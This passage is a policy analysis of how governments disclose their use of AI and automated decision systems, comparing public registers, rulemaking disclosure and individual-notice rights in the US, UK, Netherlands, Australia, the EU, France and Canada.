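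California's longer entries are much more useful than one-sentence federal ones. For example, the state's prisons department describes the California Static Risk Assessment, which scores people from 1 to 5 using factors such as age, gender and criminal record. Anyone who scores 5 is excluded from a programme that lets prisoners serve time in the community. The department can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. A prisoner's lawyer could make good use of these details.

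### Britain's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is government policy rather than law. Ministers made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies it to all departments and to those other central bodies that deal with the public.

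A department must publish a record if a tool has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect", or if it interacts directly with the public. The requirement covers tools that only assist a decision, and it applies from the pilot stage. The record describes how the tool works, how the department uses it, and what data went into it. Departments may leave out whatever they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, including details that would help people cheat. The policy encourages them to describe such details in general terms instead of deleting them. In the rare cases where even the tool's existence is secret, they publish nothing.

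On paper this is the best definition of the three, but departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 *The Guardian* found that no department had added a record since the standard became mandatory. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and the total reached 125 in spring 2026. Some of the delay came from the way the standard was rolled out. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, explains that the rollout happened in phases and began with each organisation mapping all its tools.

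UK departments face few consequences for failing to publish records of their algorithmic tools. Under the government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, they can meet their commitment by publishing a record or by showing how they plan to publish one. The policy's examples of tools that need a record include one that summarises text from members of the public for officials who then make decisions. That definition covers the Home Office's summary tool, which does nearly the same thing with asylum interviews, but the requirement wasn't enforced and the tool was still missing from the register in October 2026.

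The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends the standard to councils, police forces and other local bodies, but they don't have to use it. Police forces had submitted two records in total, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request.

### The Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies can use it to publish an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and human oversight. The government wants them to give priority to high-risk AI and to algorithms that affect how officials treat people, and to leave out what they must keep secret, such as methods of criminal investigation. Successive governments have promised to make registration a legal duty, but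 so far it rests on political commitments. (The EU's AI Act will separately require public bodies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database.)

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and reported in October 2024 that they had 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The count included experiments and harmless office tools, so citizens didn't necessarily need to know about most of the missing systems. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so they often couldn't have known which ones belonged in the register. The audit is the best check anyone has made on a register, because the auditors asked about all AI and then compared the answers with what was public, which California could also do.

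Since September 2024, an Australian federal policy has required agencies to name an official responsible for AI and publish a "transparency statement". The statements were due by the end of February 2025, and agencies must review them every year. Each statement explains in general terms why the agency uses AI, what kinds of work it uses AI for, and how it monitors the results. Agencies must also identify uses that could significantly affect the public without human review, so an official's signature alone may be enough to keep a system out of that category. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. A revised version from December 2025 also requires agencies to keep an internal register of certain uses, but Australia has no public register.

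In 2025, researchers at an Australian university centre looked for the statements of 224 agencies. They easily found 29, and a deeper search brought the total to 101. Some of the other agencies didn't have to publish one, so the true compliance rate is higher than 45%. But statements that specialists can find only through a deep search are of little use to the public.

The stronger Australian rule is a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on December 10, 2026. It covers federal agencies and larger businesses, but not intelligence agencies. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information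 these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to.

Australia's rule is an Act of Parliament enforced by a regulator, so it has more force than the British or Dutch rules. It also covers any computer program, including simple automation like Robodebt's. But the disclosure goes in a privacy policy, which describes only kinds of decisions. An agency could write that it uses software to help assess benefit claims without naming the system, giving its error rate or revealing that officers have two minutes for each file. There is no compliance record yet.

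### How a definition can empty a register

A register can be nearly empty even if every agency obeys the rule, because few systems meet the rule's definition. Lawmakers often require disclosure only for systems that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement. This keeps trivial tools such as spelling checkers off the register, but an agency that insists its officials make the decisions can nearly always claim that its software assists them only a little.

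New York City used this wording in a 2021 law on software that selects job applicants. Private employers must publish a yearly bias audit if the software substantially assists or replaces their discretion. The city's rules limit this to software that outweighs or overrides everything else. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can lawfully publish nothing if it doesn't use such software or decides that its software isn't covered.

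When California's transport department withdrew a traffic analysis tool from the inventory, it wrote that the tool does not "replace or substantially assist" decisions, although the state's statute doesn't contain the word "substantially". The word made no difference in that case, since the tool studies traffic rather than individuals, but it could determine whether a system that assesses benefit claims must be listed.

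The California Department of Technology has added a question about whether a system's output was "used for immediate decision making" or was part of a more comprehensive review. The department describes this question as derived from the statute, but the statute covers any system that assists a decision, however thorough the review that follows. An agency could use the question to exclude almost any system where an official makes the final decision.

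The statute covers only systems with a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and this weakness matters more each year. It might not cover a language model that writes three persuasive pages about a claimant's weak evidence, although an officer may well find those pages harder to resist than the single word "refuse", which is covered.

At the federal level, OMB presumes that AI used in hiring, including to screen applicants, is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this category, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Homeland Security reasoned similarly about its surveillance tools. Both agencies rely on officials making the final decision, but OMB wrote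 in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This would exclude Robodebt, and probably the algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas. The table applies four of the definitions to the kinds of system discussed so far, as if each government used every kind. The answers are interpretations of the texts, which courts have hardly tested.

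| System | US label "high-impact" | California | UK | Australian privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends refusing a disability claim; an officer signs | Yes, unless the agency denies that the output is a principal basis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarises an asylum interview | Arguable | Doubtful: a summary isn't a score or recommendation | Yes | Arguable |
| Calculates debts by fixed rules, like Robodebt | No: it isn't AI | Arguable | Doubtful: the algorithm must be "complex" | Yes |
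| A chatbot that an officer consults on his own initiative | Possibly, but the agency may not know | Possibly, but the agency may not know | Probably not | Doubtful: the agency must have "arranged for" it |

A wider definition has drawbacks too. OMB is right that it would be impracticable to make agencies report every use of ordinary commercial software individually. An inventory with 3,611 entries is already more than most citizens will read. But a government can use a narrow definition and still tell the public what it leaves out. California deserves credit for publishing the seven systems that agencies withdrew and their reasons, so the public can see that the word "substantially" was used in those reasons.

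### AI-drafted regulations

One of those seven systems analyses bills for California's finance department. The department withdrew it because it has no simplified output and doesn't materially affect any individual. British departments don't have to register models that support general policy either. All these registers are designed around decisions about particular people, so they mostly miss AI that helps write rules that apply to everyone.

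Coburn (2026) reported in *Government by AI?*, a ProPublica investigation, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard at a presentation that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department aimed to have drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, although drafting often takes many months or years. It had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, the department's general counsel told staff "We want good enough" and said they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

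SweetREX is an AI tool that searches an agency's regulations for parts that no statute requires, so that officials can consider repealing them. WIRED reported in August 2025 that associates of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, had developed it at the housing department using Google's models. In a presentation that *The Washington Post* obtained a month earlier, DOGE estimated that an AI tool of this kind could help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules.

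The lack of a statute requiring a rule is a poor reason to repeal it, because Congress usually sets a general goal and lets agencies choose the means. In 1981 the Transportation Department's road safety agency repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, which no statute had specifically required. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the repeal in 1983 because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. SweetREX might have correctly flagged the rule as not required by statute, and the repeal would still have been unlawful.

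The public probably couldn't learn from the federal inventory that AI had drafted a particular regulation. OMB lets agencies report the use of AI for "first drafts of documents" collectively, so one line could cover every memo, speech and regulation in a department. An agency would have to list the drafting of regulations separately only if it considered that use high-impact, and it isn't on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses.

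### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives the public another way to learn about government use of AI. An agency that wants to make or repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act's text doesn't mention data or models, but courts have added substantially to its requirements.

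An agency must disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including the data and assumptions it relied on. If it uses a computer model, it must explain the model's assumptions and method. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule that let truck drivers work longer, because the Transportation Department's trucking agency had not let the public comment on how it estimated the effect of long hours on crashes.

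Agencies must also answer significant comments and give genuine reasons that connect the evidence to their choice. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the explanation contrived.

How this applies to AI depends on what the tool did. Suppose the trucking agency proposes another increase in driving hours and uses AI at several stages.

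| What the AI does | What the agency must disclose |
|---|---|
| Estimates the number of extra crashes | The data, assumptions and method, as with any computer model |
| Finds a study that the agency relies on | The study, but probably not how the agency found it |
| Flags the old limit as not required by statute | The agency's own legal reasons, but probably not the flag |
| Sorts 20,000 public comments | Replies to the significant ones; whether it must disclose the sorting method is unsettled |
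| Writes the explanation of the rule | The explanation; whether it must disclose the tool is unsettled |

Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, has used public comments to ask about AI use in rulemaking. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes one such comment, on a rule that would make it easier to fire certain civil servants. The group asked the personnel office 11 questions, beginning with whether and how the office had used AI in the rulemaking. It also asked which product the office used, how the office chose and bought it, whether anyone had adapted it, and what data it was trained on. The group wanted to see the prompts and outputs, and to know what staff did with the outputs and how they checked them. Finally, it asked about data security and the involvement of people from outside the agency.

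The questions about outputs and checks are the most useful, because the answers would help a commenter find mistakes. An agency often couldn't answer the question about training data, since AI companies reveal little about it.

Ascher concedes that the Act may not cover every use of AI. If the trucking agency relies on Gemini for the claim that longer shifts hardly affect crashes, the claim is critical factual material and the agency is using Gemini much like a model. If an official has already decided everything and uses Gemini to turn her notes into paragraphs, it is closer to a word processor. Prompts and early outputs also resemble internal drafts, which courts usually let agencies keep private so that officials can think freely.

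Agencies' duty to disclose their data is less secure than it looks. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that this duty is hard to reconcile with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. A court that shared his doubts would be unlikely to make agencies publish the prompts they give AI systems.

Ascher makes a stronger case for a more modest claim, that even if an agency doesn't have to disclose, it probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure. But this works only when there is a comment period. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to skip the comment period when repealing regulations they considered unlawful, wherever the Act's "good cause" exception allows it. A tool that flags regulations as going beyond the statute would help agencies follow that instruction, and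 the public would have no comment period in which to ask how they had used it.

### The case for letting agencies draft with AI

Agencies have a serious case for using these tools. Ascher acknowledges that supporters expect AI to improve agencies' technical capacity and make it easier for the public to take part. Slow rulemaking also does harm. If a safety rule takes four years instead of one, the crashes it would prevent continue for three more years. And some of this work has always been mechanical. According to Government Executive, Cary Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories, and that software now does this work quickly and rather well.

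Supporters can add that authorship has never been public. Junior staff and contractors write drafts, and agencies sometimes borrow language from lobbyists, but courts judge the reasons in the final document. Commenters can attack a bad argument without knowing who wrote it. If disclosing AI use reduces trust in an agency even when its work is sound, as some experiments suggest, it could also invite lawsuits against good rules.

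This is convincing for sorting comments if staff check a sample of what the software set aside. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the same panel that officials could tell an AI system to ignore comments that mention race or gender. Officials could give human sorters the same instruction, but more people would have to know about it.

It is less convincing for the explanation of a rule. While writing out the reasons for longer driving hours, an official may notice that they don't work, or that nobody has considered a limit on night driving. If Gemini writes a fluent justification in 20 minutes, she can miss these problems. Commenters may catch a false statement, but they can't tell whether anyone in the agency worked through the argument. Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, told the panel that judges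 may also struggle to tell whether an agency reasoned properly if they don't know how an AI system reached its result.

Agencies could add a sentence to each proposal naming the tool and the stages at which staff used it. This would take little effort and reveal none of their private deliberations. It would not show how carefully officials checked the text, so a court that suspected a contrived explanation would still want the prompts and drafts, which may no longer exist. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported that guidance from August 2026 requires agencies to keep some AI-related material but gives them no single rule for deciding which.

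## Rules that make governments tell the person affected

A claimant can learn from a public register that the disability office has an AI system, but not whether the system assessed her claim. For that she needs *individual notice*, a statement to the person affected that an automated system played a part in the decision. The EU, France and Canada have rules that require this notice, usually alongside a duty to explain the decision. Some of these rules also give people a way to get human review.

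### What each duty would add to the refusal letter

Suppose the woman's benefit depends on whether she can walk 50 metres. Her hospital wrote that she can manage 20, and the AI system misread this as 200. The officer signed the refusal without noticing the error. The letter she receives gives the result and includes the sentence "I have considered your claim".

| Duty | What the letter would add | What she could do with it |
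|---|---|---|
| Notice | "An AI system assessed your claim and recommended refusal." | Ask what the system relied on |
| Explanation | "The system recorded that you can walk 200 metres. Had it recorded less than 50, it would have recommended an award." | See the mistake at once |
| Human review | "You can ask an officer who has not seen the recommendation to read your whole file." | Get someone to correct it |

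In this case the explanation helps her most, because she knows how far she can walk and nobody at the office does. It won't get her the benefit if the office only reruns the same system on the same hospital letter. Human review could correct the mistake without any explanation, since an officer with half an hour would probably find the right figure. But she has to request the review, and she has less reason to ask if she believes an officer has already read her file.

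A letter disclosing that AI was used in a decision does little by itself for the person who receives it. It is more useful to an advice charity that sees 30 such letters and can look for a common fault.

### The GDPR and a phone contract

The EU's GDPR contains a version of each duty. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so around the time it obtains their data, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can also ask for this information later. The disability office could meet the first duty with a privacy notice on the application form, months before it refuses anyone.

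The GDPR directly guarantees a right to human review when an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. The right is less secure when a statute authorises the automation, as it would for most benefits, because the GDPR then requires only that the statute provide suitable safeguards of its own.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its reasoning. The agency replied that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK, finding that she couldn't understand her score from the agency's statement that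 it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

CK won, but the agency told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. She sued again. The second court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false, because the score it had shown her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert advised the court that, to check the agency's account, CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated in the same way.

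In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An organisation must explain a system even if it is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

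This suits the disability claim well. The office could change the recorded walking distance from 200 metres to 40, run the system again and see whether the recommendation changes. A language model's answers vary, so the office would have to run each version several times. This test gives better evidence than the model's own explanation, because it checks what the model does. But the office also chooses which change to report. If it told her only that she would have qualified at a different age, that could be true and still not help her find the mistake.

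The court also rejected Austria's general rule against giving people access to trade secrets. An organisation that considers information secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may never see the formula, but a judge can check it with an expert's help. The ruling came more than five years after her first court victory, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract, and someone who has just lost a disability benefit may not be able to.

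The GDPR has large gaps for government decisions. Its special duties to explain apply only to solely automated decisions, though after the *SCHUFA* ruling these may include some that an officer signs. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which requires the option of human intervention in solely automated decisions but, unlike the GDPR, gives people no right to learn the logic behind them. National security is outside EU law. The GDPR covers asylum and visa offices, but member states can pass laws restricting people's rights under it for reasons such as public security or important social security objectives, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate.

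If the office gives no notice, the woman can complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. Each member state decides whether its regulator may fine public bodies. The GDPR doesn't make the refusal itself void.

These rules may change. The EU is considering a package of amendments that includes changes to the GDPR, but disagreement over its content delayed a vote planned for June 29, 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

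### The AI Act's duties and their start dates

The EU's AI Act covers signed decisions much more clearly. Under Article 26(11), an authority that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, this right applies when an authority decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing who qualifies for public benefits and examining asylum and visa applications. Neither article gives people a route to human review.

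Claimants will have to wait for most of this, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the notice duty for these uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The main reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard didn't come out until October 2026.

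The amendments didn't postpone Article 86, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and an agency could argue that until then there is no high-risk system for it to explain.

A transitional rule causes a longer delay. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. Because this rule covers the whole Act, it seems to delay Article 86 as well as the notice duty. If the disability office starts using its system on November 1, 2027, and does not change the design, it could refuse people for two years and nine months without telling them about the system. At 40,000 refusals a year, about 110,000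 refusal letters could leave out that information.

The date of purchase may not matter either. According to the regulation's preamble, the grace period depends on when a supplier first sold that type and model of system, or an organisation first put it into use. An office that buys an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 could therefore also wait until August 2030. The grace period makes sense for manufacturers, who would otherwise have to redesign and recertify products. That is a weak reason to let offices delay telling the person affected, because they can add a sentence to a letter without changing the software.

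The Act also lets a supplier conclude that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The supplier must document this assessment and register the system, and the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A tool that summarises asylum interviews might well qualify, even though a summary can determine the outcome of a case.

For policing, the notice duty follows the police data directive, which allows states to delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. EU or national law can restrict Article 86, and the Act doesn't cover military or national security uses. Regulators will be able to fine bodies that fail to give notice, though member states again decide how far this applies to public bodies. The Act does not invalidate decisions made without notice. The notice duty is not yet in force, so there is no compliance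 record to judge.

### France's statement on the decision

Since September 2017, a French law passed the year before has required any administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so explicitly in the decision. The notice must give the algorithm's purpose and tell the person affected that she can ask for more information. If she does, the administration must explain how and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to her case, and what operations it carried out.

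The duty to describe how far the algorithm contributed makes sense only if the law also covers decisions that the algorithm partly determined. The law therefore applies when an officer signs an algorithm's recommendation. It is the strongest of the European rules for the woman's claim, because the notice would arrive with the refusal, when she most needs it. She would still be entitled to an explanation only if she asked for one.

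The penalty is much narrower than the duty. Since July 2020, a *fully* automated decision without the statement has been void. If an official takes part, the law sets no such penalty, and a court would probably ask whether the omission affected the outcome or deprived the person of a safeguard. An office that omits the statement therefore has a good reason to insist that its officers make the decisions. In November 2024 France's rights ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, warned that human involvement in such decisions can be too slight to matter much, and called for stronger guarantees.

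The exemptions are broad. Administrations can leave out the statement if it would harm national defence, foreign policy, public safety, or the prevention and investigation of offences of any kind. The last exemption could cover most fraud detection, including checks on people who receive benefits. There is no general exemption for migration, though an authority might try to use those for public safety or foreign policy.

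Parliament also made a special rule for university admissions. Under a 2018 law, universities that rank applicants with an algorithm need only tell them that they can ask about the criteria and the reasons for the decision. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld this, but required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used algorithms. Applicants can therefore find out that a university used an algorithm even if they never suspected it, but too late to affect that round.

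### Canada's impact levels

Canada ties the duties to how much harm a system could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they use a system. Their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. The table compares the lowest and highest levels in the 2023 text.

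| Requirement | Level I: little or no impact | Level IV: very high impact |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | A plain-language notice wherever the department serves people, and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | One for each person refused, with the decision |
| Human decision | Not required | A human must make the final decision |
| Expert review | None | At least two experts |
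| Permission to operate | None | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, to increase transparency, improve testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign off. The guide's examples include software that recommends denying a benefit, software that summarises a client's information, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The directive also covers rule-based systems that a department might consider too simple to be AI, unless they only do arithmetic or apply clear legal criteria such as a minimum age. It would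 arguably cover Robodebt's income averaging, since the law never defined income that way.

Canada's directive covers decisions on who may enter the country and decisions to investigate someone's conduct, so it is broader than the French and EU rules in two areas where they are weakest. It exempts national security systems, although the Government of Canada encourages departments to comply as far as security allows. It also does not apply to the Canadian Armed Forces, the Canada Revenue Agency, or systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 and have not significantly modified.

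A department gives the notice before the decision, through its website, offices, letters or phone lines, and can use the same general wording for every claim. A claimant who reads that the department uses automated systems "in whole or in part" doesn't know what happened to her file. The explanation that comes with a refusal is more useful, if it is specific. An official review in late 2022 found that the directive had no criteria for a meaningful explanation, according to the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2023). The 2023 version of the directive required departments to describe the system's role, criteria and output, and the main factors behind the decision.

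The directive is weakest on enforcement. It is an instruction from the government to its own departments, and the Treasury Board decides on the consequences of breaking it. Departments must tell people about any "applicable recourse options", but this does not create a right of appeal where none exists.

Canada's Federal Court has also given little weight to whether AI took part in a decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant from Iran argued that the immigration department had used AI software called Chinook to refuse him a work permit. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision with some input from software, and that the court had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used. The department says Chinook displays information from its files and isn't AI. Chinook also dates from 2018, before the period the directive covers.

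The judge's approach is fair to an applicant when the refusal is plainly unreasonable, because the applicant wins without proving anything about the software. It is bad at catching a fault that shows up only across many cases. Each of 500 refusals can look reasonable on its own, even if the software left the same kind of evidence out of every file.

### Rights that depend on knowing

A person who never learns that the government used AI in her case has no reason to ask how. The rules differ in how much information she has to request herself.

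| Rule | What she gets without asking | What she has to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Information when she applies, if the decision is solely automated | A copy of her data, a fuller explanation, and human review where it is available |
| AI Act, once in force | Notice | An explanation |
| France | Notice in the decision | An explanation |
| Canada, at the highest levels | A general notice, and an explanation with any refusal | Whatever appeal already exists |

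Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the system misreads medical letters and wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year, and that half of those who see an explanation spot the mistake. Without notice, perhaps 1% suspect AI and ask, so 30 people see an explanation and 15 find the error. Even a perfectly clear explanation would raise that only to 30. If every letter carries a notice and 20% of people ask, 300 find it. If the explanation comes with the letter, 1,500 do. (The real number would probably be lower, since people read an explanation they asked for more carefully than one that arrives unrequested.)

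Legislators and courts have worked hard to define what an explanation must contain. In this example, they could help far more people by requiring the office to send the explanation automatically.

People who don't suspect that AI was involved may still be able to find out. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data without giving a reason, whether or not a human made the decision. The CJEU pointed out that CK could use this right to get the credit profile that had counted against her. The disability claimant could do the same, and the copy should include the system's score or its summary of her medical reports. An advice charity could routinely make such requests for all its clients. This works only if the office keeps the system's real output and hands it over, and CK's experience gives some reason for doubt.

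Regulators that wait for complaints can't reliably judge compliance by how many they receive. An office that hides its AI system completely will probably receive no complaints about missing notices, while one that discloses its system badly may receive hundreds.

An auditor can test compliance without waiting for a complaint. She can draw a random sample of refusals, check the computer logs for AI use, and see whether each letter mentions it. If one letter in ten wrongly omits the notice, a sample of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of including none of those letters. Such an audit would detect a hidden official system, but not an officer who pastes medical reports into a chatbot on his own phone.

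### What should happen when notice is missing

France's penalty for fully automated decisions is the most severe available. If it also covered decisions signed by an official, governments could no longer avoid it by having someone sign in name only. The extra work would be less than it sounds, since even if the office left the notice out of every letter for a year, about 12 officers could reconsider the 40,000 refusals in a year of 220 working days, at 15 files a day each.

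Voiding decisions made without notice has other drawbacks. If it happened automatically, it would cancel awards as well as refusals, and an office could use its own failure to give notice to take money back from people. Only the claimant should be able to have a decision voided for this reason. The office might also run the same system again and send the same refusal with a notice attached, so an officer who reads the file has to make the new decision.

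A milder rule would let the refusal stand if the office can show that its failure to tell the claimant about the AI system made no difference. This avoids repeating the decision when a claimant clearly doesn't qualify. But the office holds nearly all the evidence, and the claimant lost the chance to find a mistake that nobody has yet looked for. The office should at least have to produce the system's output and the record of how long the officer had the file open.

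Fines and fixed payments are easier to administer. If 40,000 letters lacked the notice, paying €100 for each would cost the office €4 million, and people wouldn't have to prove any loss. But the payment wouldn't restore anyone's benefit, and taxpayers would bear the cost. A fine would be worse for claimants, because the money would move from one part of the government to another and they would get none of it.

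Delaying the deadline for appeals looks better than any of these. Claimants usually have a few weeks or months to appeal, and the law could start that period only when the office gives proper notice. Awards would stay in place, and the office would not have to redo decisions that claimants accept. An office that hid its system for five years would have 200,000 refusals still open to challenge. If 5% of those people appealed, it would face 10,000 appeals at once, which gives offices a good reason to send the notice in the first place. The drawbacks are that the office could not be sure of its budget for years and that old medical evidence is harder to judge.

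None of these remedies helps people who still don't know about the omission. Once it is discovered, the office should therefore have to write to everyone affected, which costs little more than postage.
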